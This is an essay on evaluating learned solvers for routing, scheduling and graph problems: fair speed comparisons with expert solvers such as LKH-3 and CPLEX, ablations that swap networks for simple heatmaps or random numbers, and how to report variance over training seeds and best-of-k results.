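The DIMACS competition for the CVRP in 2021 and 2022 scored solvers by the primal integral. According to DIMACS's *Capacitated VRP* page, teams first ran their solvers on their own computers under a control program that checked each solution, recorded the time and stopped the solver at the limit. The organisers then ran the finalists' solvers on the competition's machines. DIMACS's *CVRP Competition Updates* (2021) state that the organisers fixed a PassMark value for each registered machine and kept the same best known solutions as references throughout, even if someone found better ones. This is a sensible use of PassMark because the organisers relied on rough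 conversions to choose the finalists but not the winner.

### LKH-3 in fast mode

Expert solvers can be set to run quickly, though learned solvers are often presented as the fast alternative to them. Feng and colleagues compared fast settings of both kinds of solver on eleven TSPLIB maps. They ran LKH-3 with 1,000 rounds of search and POPMUSIC, a quick method of preparing its candidate sets. They also ran three learned solvers: LEHD building one tour greedily, DIFUSCO with 50 refinement steps, and SIL with 10 rebuilding steps. The table shows the smallest and largest maps.

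| Solver | pr1002 (1,002 cities) | d18512 (18,512 cities) |
|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.70% in 0.2 s | 1.22% in 5 s |
| SIL | 0.82% in 27 s | 5.56% in 41 s |
| DIFUSCO | 4.25% in 3 s | 30.67% in 266 s |
| LEHD | 17.02% in 6 s | 29.64% in 4,767 s |

LKH-3 had the smallest gap and the shortest time on all eleven maps. The difference in hardware doesn't weaken this result, because the learned solvers had a GPU and LKH-3 didn't. Any conversion that counts GPU time as more than CPU time would increase LKH-3's lead in time.

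The running times in the table also grow at very different rates. The larger map has about 18 times as many cities as the smaller one. LKH-3 took 25 times as long on it, LEHD about 800 times and SIL only 1.5 times. A time limit proportional to the number of cities would therefore become harder for LEHD to meet as maps grow, and easier for SIL.

SIL's results show how a misleading speed claim can arise. Its fast mode took 27 to 42 seconds on each of these maps, while LKH-3 averaged 65 seconds on the easy TSP set in the main FrontierCO experiment, with a gap of 0.03%. Someone comparing these times could report that SIL is considerably faster and only slightly worse in quality. But LKH-3's fast mode took at most 5 seconds and also produced better solutions than SIL.

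Feng and colleagues report geometric mean times for the main experiment, which reduce the influence of a few slow instances. For example, the geometric mean of 1 second and 3,600 seconds is 60 seconds, whereas the ordinary average is about 1,800. Solvers were allowed up to an hour per instance, but some stopped well before that. On the hard TSP set, LKH-3's mean time was 21 seconds and its gap was 2.89%. It would probably have done better with a setting that made it search for the full hour.

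### Job-shop scheduling in a minute

The best evidence in FrontierCO for a fast learned solver comes from the flexible job-shop problem, a scheduling problem in which each step of a job can run on any of several machines, so the solver must choose both the machine and the order. The expert solver was CPLEX, IBM's commercial optimiser. The learned solvers were MPGN, which builds a schedule step by step, and L-RHO, which splits a long schedule into overlapping stretches of time and uses a neural network to guide how each is solved.

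| Solver | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX | 0.00% in 702 s | 0.01% in 3,600 s |
| L-RHO | 27.20% in 21 s | 1.03% in 58 s |
| MPGN | 12.78% in 9 s | 1.50% in 69 s |

On the hard set, the learned solvers came within 1.0 to 1.5% of the best known solutions in about a minute, while CPLEX ran for the full hour on every instance. A factory that has to reschedule whenever a machine breaks down might well prefer a schedule that is 1% longer but ready in a minute.

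Whether to use a learned solver depends on how good CPLEX's schedule is after a minute, which Feng and colleagues do not report. CPLEX's one-hour running time doesn't help to answer this, because an exact solver keeps running until it has a proof or reaches the limit. CPLEX could have found a schedule within 0.5% in the first minute and spent the rest of the hour on small improvements and a proof. It could also have had a gap of 5% after a minute, in which case the learned solvers would have a real advantage. Running CPLEX again with a 60-second limit would answer the question.

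The comparison also lacks a trivial baseline, such as a rule that always starts the step with the most work left after it. The same two learned solvers had gaps of 12.8% and 27.2% on the easy set, so their results on the hard set may depend on features of those instances.

### When "faster at nearly equal quality" is a fair claim

A learned solver can be useful without having the smallest gap, and many papers claim that one is much faster than an expert solver and almost as good. To support this claim, researchers have to run the expert solver for as long as the learned solver took and show that the expert solver's solutions are worse at that point. Comparing a network's two-second run with an expert solver's default one-hour run doesn't support the claim, because the expert solver may have found equally good solutions within two seconds.

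Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles*, come close to this standard. Their network proposes many solutions in parallel and keeps the best. On 35 maximum cut graphs with 800 to 10,000 vertices, it had an average gap of 0.87% after 0.207 seconds. It was faster than Gurobi with a one-second limit and found better solutions. They also ran breakout local search (BLS), a heuristic designed for maximum cut, which had a gap of 0.22% after one second and 0.14% after ten. They didn't run BLS for 0.2 seconds, so it isn't clear that the network is better even at that time limit.

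The size of the quality loss matters as much as the speed. Soleymani and colleagues also tested their network on the quadratic assignment problem, which asks where to place facilities so that heavy traffic between them covers short distances. The network took 0.036 seconds and had an average gap of 26.4%, while the heuristic RoTS had a gap of 0.04% after one second. The network was 28 times faster, but its solutions were far worse. Researchers should decide before they see the results how large a loss they will accept.

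A speed-up should compare the times at which both solvers reach the same gap. Suppose a network reaches a 1% gap in 2 seconds, and an expert solver reaches 1% after 20 seconds and 0.1% after 200. The network is ten times faster at reaching 1%. Dividing 200 by 2 would give a speed-up of 100, but the expert solver used most of the 200 seconds to improve on its 1% solution. If either solver's result is the best of several attempts, the time for all of them should count.

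When the hardware differs, the speed-up should be large enough to survive any plausible conversion, so a speed-up of 1.5 would not show that a method is faster. On the quadratic assignment problem, the closest neural rival to Soleymani and colleagues' method had the same gap of 26.4% but took 1.56 seconds, about 43 times as long. Soleymani and colleagues copied the rivals' times from earlier papers that used other machines. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, but point out that their method would still be the fastest if every rival ran ten times faster.

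A fair summary of the maximum cut result is that the network, using a GPU, comes within 0.7 percentage points of BLS's one-second result in about a fifth of the time. Whether saving 0.8 seconds is worth losing 0.7 points depends on the application. The time saved hardly matters to someone who solves one instance a day, but it could matter a great deal in a program that solves several new instances a second.

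## Separating the learned part from the search around it

In many learned solvers, the network is only a small part of the program. In FrontierCO, for example, DeepACO builds routes with the help of a network and then runs HGS, the expert CVRP solver, on the result. Feng and colleagues report an average gap of 4.42% for this combination after about 50 seconds, and 0.11% for HGS alone after an hour. They didn't run HGS alone for 50 seconds, so we can't tell from their results whether the network helped HGS or only used up some of its time.

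An ablation answers this kind of question. The researcher removes or replaces one part of a solver and measures how the results change.

### How to run an ablation

The simplest ablation removes the model. The search usually still needs an input, so the researcher replaces the model's output with a constant or random numbers. If the gap hardly changes, the model contributes little.

A network can beat random numbers without having learned anything useful, so the next step is to replace it with a trivial rule. Good TSP tours mostly use short edges, so a network that had only learned to prefer short edges would easily beat random numbers. A rule that scores edges by length has the same preference and needs no training.

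After replacing the network, the researcher retunes the search for each version, with the same number of trials and on instances outside the test set. Designers choose search settings that suit their own network, and those settings may work badly with the replacement.

Finally, every version gets the same total time, including the time taken to run the network. If a solver runs its network for 4 seconds and its search for 6, the version without the network should search for 10 seconds. Researchers often skip the last two steps, and skipping either tends to make the network look more useful than it is.

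### How a heatmap steers tree search

The most thorough ablations are of TSP solvers that combine a heatmap with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The network scores every edge once, and the search then runs on a CPU, using those scores to find a tour.

The search draws a random starting tour in which high-scoring edges are more likely to appear. It then tries k-opt moves, each of which removes k edges and reconnects the pieces with k new ones. To choose a new edge from city i to city j, it computes

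Z_ij = W_ij / Ω_i + α √( ln(M + 1) / (Q_ij + 1) )

W_ij is the edge's weight, which starts at 100 times its heatmap score, and Ω_i normalises the weights at city i. M is the number of moves tried so far, and Q_ij is the number of times the search has chosen this edge. The first term favours edges with high weights, the second favours edges the search has rarely chosen, and α sets the balance between them.

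When a move shortens the tour, the search keeps it and raises the weights of the new edges. Otherwise it starts again from a new random tour. At the time limit, it returns the best tour found. The updated weights give the search its own information about good edges, which probably explains how it can recover from a poor heatmap.

### Simple heatmaps against learned ones

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, pointed out that the networks are trained without the search, so their training doesn't reward heatmaps that help the search. They proposed a replacement, SoftDist, which scores an edge of length d by e^(−d/τ) and scales the scores at each city to add up to 1. Its only parameter, τ, controls how quickly scores fall as edges get longer, and they set it by running the search with many values.

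With the search's default settings, SoftDist had smaller gaps than two learned heatmaps, Att-GCN and DIMES, at 500, 1,000 and 10,000 cities. It also beat a third, UTSP, at 500 and 1,000 cities, the only sizes with UTSP results. Only DIFUSCO had smaller gaps than SoftDist, and generating its heatmaps took 1.7 to 3.6 times as long as running the search.

When Xia and colleagues replaced the default search settings with those used by UTSP's designers, UTSP's gap on 500 cities fell from 3.41% to 1.09%, in less than half the search time. With the same settings, a heatmap with the same tiny value for every edge had a gap of 1.06%. Someone who compared UTSP under its own settings with rivals under the defaults would have credited the network with an improvement that came from the search.

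The 2025 version of *Beyond the Heatmap* tuned the search for each heatmap by trying combinations of settings on separate uniform maps. On 10,000 cities, with 100 seconds per map, DIMES had a gap of 4.86% with the best settings and 91.31% with the worst. On 1,000 cities, an empty heatmap, with a score of zero for every edge, had a gap of 5.49% with default settings and 1.06% with tuned ones.

The study also introduced a nearest-neighbour prior. In optimal tours of random maps, more than 94% of edges lead to one of a city's five nearest neighbours, and more than 99% to one of the ten nearest. The prior gives each edge a score equal to how often optimal tours use a neighbour of that rank. The table shows the average gaps on the test maps after tuning.

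| Heatmap | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.66% | 1.16% | 3.79% |
| UTSP | 0.90% | 1.53% | not run |
| Att-GCN | 0.69% | 1.09% | 3.02% |
| DIMES | 0.69% | 1.11% | 3.05% |
| SoftDist | 0.43% | 0.80% | 2.94% |
| Nearest-neighbour prior | 0.50% | 0.85% | 2.13% |
| DIFUSCO | 0.33% | 0.53% | 2.36% |

(The main results print 0.43% for DIMES on 500 cities, but that doesn't fit the tour length beside it, and the appendix has 0.69%.)

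The prior beat every learned heatmap on 10,000 cities and all but DIFUSCO on the smaller maps. UTSP did worse than using no heatmap. DIFUSCO led on the smaller maps, but it also had more time. Generating its heatmaps for the 1,000-city test set took 11.9 minutes on top of 3.3 minutes of search, while the prior needed only the 3.3 minutes.

*Beyond the Heatmap* calls the prior parameter-free, which slightly overstates the case, because counting the ranks requires a set of solved maps. But the counts barely change with map size. The prior calculated from 500-city maps had a gap of 2.13% on 10,000 cities, while DIFUSCO's gap rose from 2.36% to 5.27% when its network was trained on 500-city maps.

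Some of the performance credited to the learned heatmaps also comes from processing after the network has finished. For 10,000 cities, DIFUSCO's standard pipeline builds a tour greedily from the network's scores, improves it with 2-opt, and uses the result to correct the heatmap. With default search settings, the gap was 2.69% with this processing and 45.20% without it.

The study's best evidence for learning comes from TSPLIB maps with 500 to 2,000 cities, where DIFUSCO had the smallest gap under all three sets of search settings tested. With settings tuned on uniform maps, its gap was 2.38%, compared with 10.08% for the prior and 15.24% for the empty heatmap. With the default settings, the prior was much closer, at 3.63% compared with DIFUSCO's 2.87%. On larger TSPLIB maps, the prior again had a smaller gap than DIFUSCO.

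None of these heatmaps makes the tree search competitive with LKH-3. Xia and colleagues ran both on the same CPU for the same time. With default search settings, LKH-3's gap was less than a tenth of any heatmap solver's on 500 and 1,000 cities and at most about a third on 10,000.

### A better search leaves less for the network to do

Lin, Mei and Zhang (2026) later tested heatmaps with a different search, ant colony optimisation, in *HeatACO*. This search builds many tours at random in each round, favouring short edges and edges that appeared in the best earlier tours. HeatACO multiplies these preferences by a factor taken from the heatmap. Removing that factor leaves a standard ant colony search, so they could run the same program with and without learned guidance, using the same settings and 5,000 rounds for both.

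They also varied the local search that improves each tour. 3-opt, which replaces three edges at a time, is stronger than 2-opt.

| Local search | Cities | No heatmap | DIMES heatmap | DIFUSCO heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 7.73% | 5.91% | 1.07% |
| 2-opt | 1,000 | 0.42% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| 3-opt | 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| None | 10,000 | 38.32% | 27.36% | 9.20% |
| 2-opt | 10,000 | 1.19% | 1.29% | 1.49% |
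| 3-opt | 10,000 | 0.41% | 0.44% | 0.81% |

The heatmaps helped on every map without local search, but with 2-opt on 10,000 cities they made the result worse on all 16 maps. Lin and colleagues suggest that local search finds the same good edges that the heatmap identifies, leaving the heatmap little to add. They didn't retune the search for each version, and different settings might reduce the harm at 10,000 cities. The times also exclude the network, and including it would count further against the heatmaps.

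Changing the search mattered more than changing the heatmap. The ant colony search with 2-opt and no heatmap reached a gap of 1.19% on 10,000 cities in about two minutes on eight CPU cores. With tree search, the best learned heatmap, DIFUSCO's, reached a gap of 2.35% after 17 minutes of searching.

### Random numbers in place of a network

Researchers had already found a similar problem in a well-known solver for maximum independent set. In 2018, Zhuwen Li, Qifeng Chen and Vladlen Koltun trained a network to estimate how likely each vertex is to belong to a large independent set. Their tree search adds the most probable vertices to a partial solution, stores it, and later picks a stored partial solution to extend. It also uses the graph reductions and local search from KaMIS, the expert solver.

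Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022), in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, rewrote the solver and replaced the network's output with random numbers. On hard graphs derived from logic problems, the average independent set had 426.25 vertices with the network and 426.48 with random numbers. On graphs from a DIMACS challenge, the averages were 76.49 and 76.51. The random version also had a better rule for choosing which partial solution to extend, which could hide a loss from removing the network, but only a tiny one.

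The KaMIS routines accounted for most of the performance. Without them, the rewritten solver found a complete solution for only 2 of the 500 logic graphs in 30 seconds, although its network had trained on graphs of that type.

The same test had the opposite result for LwD, which learns by reinforcement and ran without the KaMIS routines. Replacing its network's output with random numbers made its solutions noticeably worse, so the network was useful. The later study by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, is less encouraging for independent set solvers that pair a network with local search. In that study, a greedy rule with the same local search beat DIFUSCO.

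### Linear regression in place of a network

In *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut*, Nath and Kuhnle (2024) examined ECO-DQN, a solver that repeatedly moves one vertex to the other side of the cut. Its network chooses the vertex using seven hand-written features, including how much the cut would change if the vertex moved and how long ago the vertex last moved.

Tabu search, a classical heuristic, uses almost the same information. At each step it makes the best available move, even if that worsens the cut, and it forbids a vertex that has just moved from moving again for a fixed number of steps. This stops the search from returning immediately to the local optimum it has just left.

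Nath and Kuhnle kept only these two features and replaced the network with linear regression. On 16 sets of test graphs, the simplified solver had a better average approximation ratio than ECO-DQN on seven, a worse one on four and the same on five. Plain tabu search beat ECO-DQN on nine sets and lost on two. These are best-of-50 results, and many of the differences are only a few thousandths.

Networks did improve weaker heuristics in the same benchmark. On one set of weighted grid-like graphs, a simple greedy rule had a ratio of 0.838, compared with 0.960 for S2V-DQN, which uses a network to make the greedy rule's choices, and 0.989 for tabu search. The learned solver ANYCSP beat tabu search on 11 of the 16 sets and tied on the rest. However, ANYCSP took more than ten times as long as the classical heuristics, and the benchmark compared solvers after the same number of steps rather than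 the same running time.

### Where the network does help

FrontierCO includes two ablations in which the network clearly improved the result. The table gives average gaps on the easy sets.

| Problem | Without the network | With the network | Expert solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 2-opt: 20.09% | DIFUSCO: 4.19% | LKH-3: 0.03% |
| Facility location | SCIP: 6.50% | GCNN: 3.22% | Gurobi: 0.00% |

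SCIP is a non-commercial exact solver. Here, GCNN, the network by Gasse and colleagues, replaces SCIP's own rule for choosing which variable to split on in branch-and-bound.

In both cases the network improved a weak method, but the improved method still fell far short of the expert solver. Feng and colleagues draw the same conclusion and say it is unclear whether networks would help strong heuristics as much as weak ones.

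The 2-opt baseline looks unusually weak. Its primal gap of 20.09% is about what the nearest neighbour rule achieves without any local search. Farthest insertion, another simple construction rule, had relative gaps of 10.6 to 12.3% on the uniform maps used by Xia and colleagues. The 2-opt runs therefore probably started from very poor tours or stopped early. DIFUSCO builds a tour greedily from its heatmap before applying 2-opt, so a fairer ablation would build the tour greedily from edge lengths and apply the same 2-opt. That would probably shrink the 16-point difference considerably.

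The branching result is cleaner because both versions use SCIP and ran for about an hour, but it didn't carry over to harder instances. On the hard facility location set, GCNN and two other learned branching rules all have an average gap of exactly 55.35%. Three rules trained in different ways would be unlikely to tie exactly if their choices affected the gap, so SCIP probably spent most of the hour on work that comes before branching.

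There is some evidence that learning can improve a strong solver too. NeuroLKH keeps LKH's search but takes the candidate edges and the city penalties from a network. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, it found the best known tour more often than LKH with its default settings.

### What an ablation cannot show

The measured contribution of a learned component depends on the search around it. In Lin and colleagues' results on 1,000 cities, DIFUSCO's heatmap improved results by 6.7 percentage points without local search, 0.2 with 2-opt and 0.02 with 3-opt. All three figures are correct, but a paper that reports only the first would give a misleading impression of what the network adds to a good solver.

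A method that replaces a network can still involve learning. The linear regression that matched ECO-DQN was trained, and SoftDist's τ came from a search over sample maps. These experiments show that a large network was unnecessary for those results, but they don't rule out learning something from data.

A weak search may also cause a poor result. Lin and colleagues list four optimality gaps for the same DIFUSCO network on 1,000-city maps: 13.06% with greedy tour construction, 1.07% with ant colony search, 0.53% with tree search and 0.20% with ant colony search and 2-opt. An ablation that used only greedy construction would miss most of the information in the network's heatmap.

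*TSP with Predictions* (2026) gives an algorithm that turns any heatmap into a tour no longer than the optimum plus 2η, where η is the heatmap's distance from an optimal tour, summed over all edges. If the optimum is 100 and η is 3, the tour is at most 106 long. This guarantee improves steadily as the heatmap becomes more accurate, whereas in the tree search a better heatmap doesn't always produce a better tour. A heatmap that added nothing to tree search could therefore still be useful with an algorithm like this one, but testing this would require a new experiment with that algorithm.

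## Repeating runs over seeds and reporting the spread

Training the same network twice produces two models with different gaps, and a solver that makes random choices may return a different tour each time it runs. The gap from one experiment is therefore one of many that the same method could have produced. Several of the differences in the previous section were a few tenths of a point or less, so it matters how much a gap varies between repeated experiments.

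### Where the randomness comes from

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. With the same seed, a program normally makes the same random choices. The training seed sets the network's starting weights and usually the training instances and their order, so it determines which network training produces. The run seed determines the random choices a finished solver makes while it works on an instance, such as the starting tours in a tree search.

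Test instances from a generator also add randomness, because another 100 instances would give a slightly different average gap. Expert solvers use random seeds too, so Vidal ran HGS ten times on each instance, and Ba and colleagues did the same with HGS and AILS-II.

Exact solvers also depend on a seed, which is easier to overlook because they end with a proof of optimality. Branch-and-bound often finds several equally promising variables to split on, and how it breaks the tie can lead to very different subproblems. Changing Gurobi's seed or reordering the constraints can therefore make solving several times slower or faster, an effect known as performance variability. The optimum stays the same, but the best solution Gurobi finds within a one-hour limit may change, so a single run on a hard instance is weak evidence of its speed or solution quality on that instance.

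Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable but doesn't show how much the seed affects the result. In *GzDRL* (2026), a study of simulated robots, five training runs with the same seed all scored 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.27, or 7% of the average. The identical scores show that the software is reliable, but only the runs with different seeds give any idea of what someone else would get from the method.

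### What the number after the plus-or-minus sign means

Suppose researchers train a solver three times, and the three networks have average gaps of 1.0%, 1.4% and 1.8% on the same test set. The mean is 1.4%. The differences from the mean are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and their squares add up to 0.32. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root gives the sample standard deviation, 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by 3 instead gives the population standard deviation, 0.33 percentage points.

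The standard error estimates how far the mean of these three runs is likely to be from the mean of a very large number of runs. It is the sample standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or 0.4/√3 = 0.23. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true mean 95% of the time. For three runs, Student's t-distribution gives an interval that extends 4.30 standard errors, or 0.99, either side of the mean, so the interval is about 0.4% to 2.4%.

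| What the paper puts after the ± | Result for the same three runs |
|---|---|
| Sample standard deviation | 1.4 ± 0.40 |
| Population standard deviation | 1.4 ± 0.33 |
| Standard error | 1.4 ± 0.23 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 1.4 ± 0.99 |

*CLIVO* (2026), on choosing training data for language models, reports the sample standard deviation over three runs for its own method but the population standard deviation over three runs for the baselines. With three runs, the sample standard deviation is 22% larger, so a baseline's ± 0.23 would be ± 0.28 if reported the same way as the paper's own method. The paper labels both, so readers can convert between them.

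Readers also need to know what varied between the results. The standard deviation over instances measures how much harder some instances are than others for the solver. The standard deviation over training seeds measures how much the result depends on chance in training. *Dynamic Multi-Depot Vehicle Routing with Online Requests* (2026) reports both. Over five training seeds, the average objective was 430.1 ± 2.5. In the ablation, the standard deviation over 20 delivery scenarios was between 50 and 59, with average objectives of 414 to 434. A reader who mistook the spread over scenarios for the spread over seeds would think that training was about twenty times more variable than it was.

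The tables in FrontierCO have a ± after every gap but don't define it. It must be the spread over instances, because Feng and colleagues tested one trained version of each network and one program from each search by a language model. They also seem to have calculated the standard deviation by dividing by the number of instances rather than one fewer. DeepACO's 27.69 ± 36.18 on the ten hard CVRP instances fits the two failures described earlier only if they divided by ten, since dividing by nine would give at least 38.1.

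Feng and colleagues write that FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs, outperforms HGS. On the same ten instances, the FunSearch program had a gap of 6.52 ± 2.67 and HGS had a gap of 6.74 ± 2.50. The lead of 0.22 points is much smaller than the standard error over instances, which is about 0.9 for FunSearch and 0.8 for HGS. Because both solvers solved the same instances, a paired test of the kind described in the next section would be a better guide, but it would not show how well a program from a second FunSearch search would perform.

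### Why more runs of one network don't help

For a fixed test set, the uncertainty in a method's average gap has two parts:

variance of the mean gap = s_train² / S + s_run² / (S × R × N)

S is the number of trained networks, R the number of runs of each network on each instance, and N the number of instances. s_train is the standard deviation of the average gap across networks trained with different seeds. s_run is the standard deviation of the gap across runs of one network on one instance. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

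Suppose s_train is 0.4 percentage points and s_run is 1.0, and researchers run one network ten times on each of 100 instances. Training contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to the variance, and the runs contribute 1.0²/1,000 = 0.001. The standard error is 0.40 percentage points, and more than 99% of the variance comes from having trained only one network. Running it a thousand times per instance instead of ten would leave the standard error at 0.40.

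Training ten networks and running each once per instance takes the same 1,000 solving runs. The variance falls to 0.016 + 0.001, and the standard error to 0.13. Researchers who can run only a few more experiments should therefore usually use them to train more networks.

To estimate s_train, researchers can take the standard deviation of the networks' average gaps. This slightly overstates s_train because averaging leaves some run noise, with variance s_run²/(R × N). In the example that variance is 0.001, which is small enough to ignore. With one run on each of ten instances it would be 0.1, and researchers should subtract it from the squared standard deviation.

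Testing sometimes adds more variation to scores than differences between the trained models do. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical training runs of a language model that carries out software tasks. The scores varied by 1.5 points on a benchmark with 500 tasks and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks. If differences between the trained models were the main cause, the size of the benchmark would hardly matter, so most of the variation on each benchmark probably came from testing. Variation from testing is usually easier to reduce in routing, where tour length is a less noisy measurement than a pass-or-fail result.

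The formula applies to one fixed test set. For a claim about all the maps a generator can produce, the variance has a third term, s_inst²/N, where s_inst is the standard deviation of the gap over instances. If s_inst is 2 points and N is 100, this adds 0.04 to the variance.

A fixed test set also makes s_train harder to interpret. One network may beat another because it is better, or because the test happens to contain maps that suit it. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and found that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. When he split the test images in half, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage was luck with particular images.

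Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and distribution shift, in which some networks really were better than others. Learned solvers trained on uniform maps and tested on library maps face distribution shift. Jordan studied image classifiers, not routing networks, but his results suggest that training seeds matter most in the tests closest to real use.

### How many training runs are enough

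Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which many learned solvers also use. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups as if they were two methods. The difference was statistically significant, with a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods are really equal) of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will always produce groups that look very different, so the experiment shows that such a result is possible but not how often it occurs.

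*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives a similar example. Two sets of runs of the same algorithm, each with five seeds, differed with a p-value of 0.031, and a second test also found a significant difference. A test with a 5% threshold gives a false positive in about one in twenty comparisons of equal methods, however many seeds there are. More seeds make the false differences smaller and real ones easier to detect.

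Colas and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the number of seeds based on the size of the difference they want to detect. A simpler starting point is the width of the confidence interval. The table assumes a sample standard deviation of 0.4 points for every number of runs.

| Training runs | Multiply the standard deviation by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 | ± 3.59 |
| 3 | 2.48 | ± 0.99 |
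| 5 | 1.24 | ± 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.72 | ± 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.47 | ± 0.19 |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the confidence interval, and halving it again takes about twelve runs. Five is a reasonable target for a paper's main result. Three runs give a rough idea of the spread, but it can be badly misleading. If the noise is normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated from three runs is less than half the true value 22% of the time. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against concluding from a few runs that the variance is low.

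Researchers often compute intervals by the bootstrap, which makes fewer assumptions than the t-distribution. It draws thousands of new samples of the same size from the results, with repeats allowed, and takes the range of the middle 95% of their averages. With gaps of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, one draw in 27 (3.7%) consists of 1.0 three times. This is more than the 2.5% the method cuts off at each end, so the interval is 1.0 to 1.8. If the noise is symmetric, the true mean lies outside the range of three results a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains it only 75% of the time.

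Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets to see what a paper with a few runs could have reported. The algorithm OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. They estimate that a reliable comparison of medians on this benchmark would take 50 to 100 runs, which is more than most projects can run.

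For three to ten runs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends reporting intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. Both the intervals and the mean need adapting for learned solvers. If a solver fails on a fifth of the instances, the interquartile mean drops every failure. The bootstrap used to compute the intervals resamples the runs of each game separately, which works because each game has its own networks. A single routing network solves all the test instances, so the bootstrap has to resample whole networks and keep each one's results together.

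Resampling the test instances can't replace training more networks. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), which is about language models rather than combinatorial optimisation, handles this well. It computes t-intervals from three training seeds and doesn't count bootstrap samples from one network as additional training runs.

### The best of k attempts

Many papers run a solver k times on each instance and report the best result. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of 10 runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. A solver with an average gap of 3% and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point would have a reported gap of about 1.5% with 10 runs and 0.8% with 50. The effect is smaller for solvers that are close to optimal, because a gap can't fall below zero and the noise is no longer normal.

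"Best of 10 runs" can mean the best attempt on each instance or the best complete pass over the test set, and the size of the effect depends on which is reported. In the same example, the average over 100 instances has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so the best of ten passes is about 0.15 points below the mean, compared with 1.5 for the best attempt on each instance.

Best-of-k is legitimate if the time for all k attempts counts and rival solvers get the same total time. A user can also pick the best tour, since comparing tours only takes adding up their lengths and doesn't require knowing the optimum. Many construction networks work this way. The *MixRoute* network for 100-city problems (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts a separate tour from each city and keeps the best. This is part of the method, so its running time includes all 100 tours.

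Comparisons become unfair when the solvers get different numbers of attempts. In the maximum cut benchmark discussed in the previous section, Nath and Kuhnle took the best of 50 random starts for most solvers but ran S2V-DQN and the simple greedy rule once, because both always give the same answer. On one set of weighted random graphs, reversible greedy, which starts from a random division and can undo its moves, averaged a ratio of 0.911, against 0.906 for S2V-DQN. Nath and Kuhnle take such results as evidence that randomness helps local search. They may be right, but a lead this small could come entirely from the 49 extra attempts.

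A user who trains one network can't expect the result of the luckiest training run, and that run shouldn't be selected on the test set. Henderson and colleagues criticise papers that ran several trials and reported only the top few. Agarwal and colleagues show that this kind of selection can reverse a comparison. The CURL algorithm's published scores were maximums over evaluations, and when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, DER did far better than CURL, although CURL's paper had reported CURL ahead.

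Researchers who want to release the best of several networks should choose it on separate validation instances and report its result on the test set. They should also report the average over all the networks, because another group repeating the method should expect that result.

### What papers on learned solvers report

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to state in a checklist whether they report error bars or other information on statistical significance. Under its guidelines, they should also state what variation the bars cover and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

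Papers on learned solvers often say that the field doesn't repeat runs over seeds and report the spread. *Learning to Insert for Constructive Neural Vehicle Routing Solver* (2025), which introduced L2C-Insert, states that researchers typically don't evaluate such methods by error bars or statistical significance. *Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) states that the usual measures are the gap and the running time.

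*Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) gives a better reason, which is that neural solvers typically operate deterministically. This is correct for a network that always takes the highest-scoring option, and s_run is then zero. But s_train is unchanged, and it is usually the larger term. *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (2025) answers "No", citing computational and time constraints.

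Some of the 2026 papers report more. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) gives standard deviations over five run seeds and concludes that the solver is stable to "random initialization". All five runs used the same trained weights, so the phrase doesn't refer to the network's starting weights, as readers might assume. *LINC* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals over test instances for three seeds chosen beforehand, and states that these intervals don't cover the full variance of training.

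*Dynamic Multi-Depot Vehicle Routing with Online Requests* reports results for five repetitions of the full training process. Each repetition used the same training scenarios and changed only the random choices, such as the starting weights, so the reported ± 2.5 does not include variation from the choice of training scenarios.

These papers are not a random sample, but they suggest that reporting one network's average gap is still normal and that repeating the training is unusual. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports one gap, to three decimals, for each of 12 TSP networks of different depths and widths trained on uniform 100-city maps. Among the narrowest networks, going from 24 to 42 layers cut the gap on uniform maps from 0.106% to 0.070%, but on clustered maps of the same size the gap rose from 0.584% to 1.126%. With a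 single run per network, readers can't tell how much of either change came from depth and how much from the training seed.

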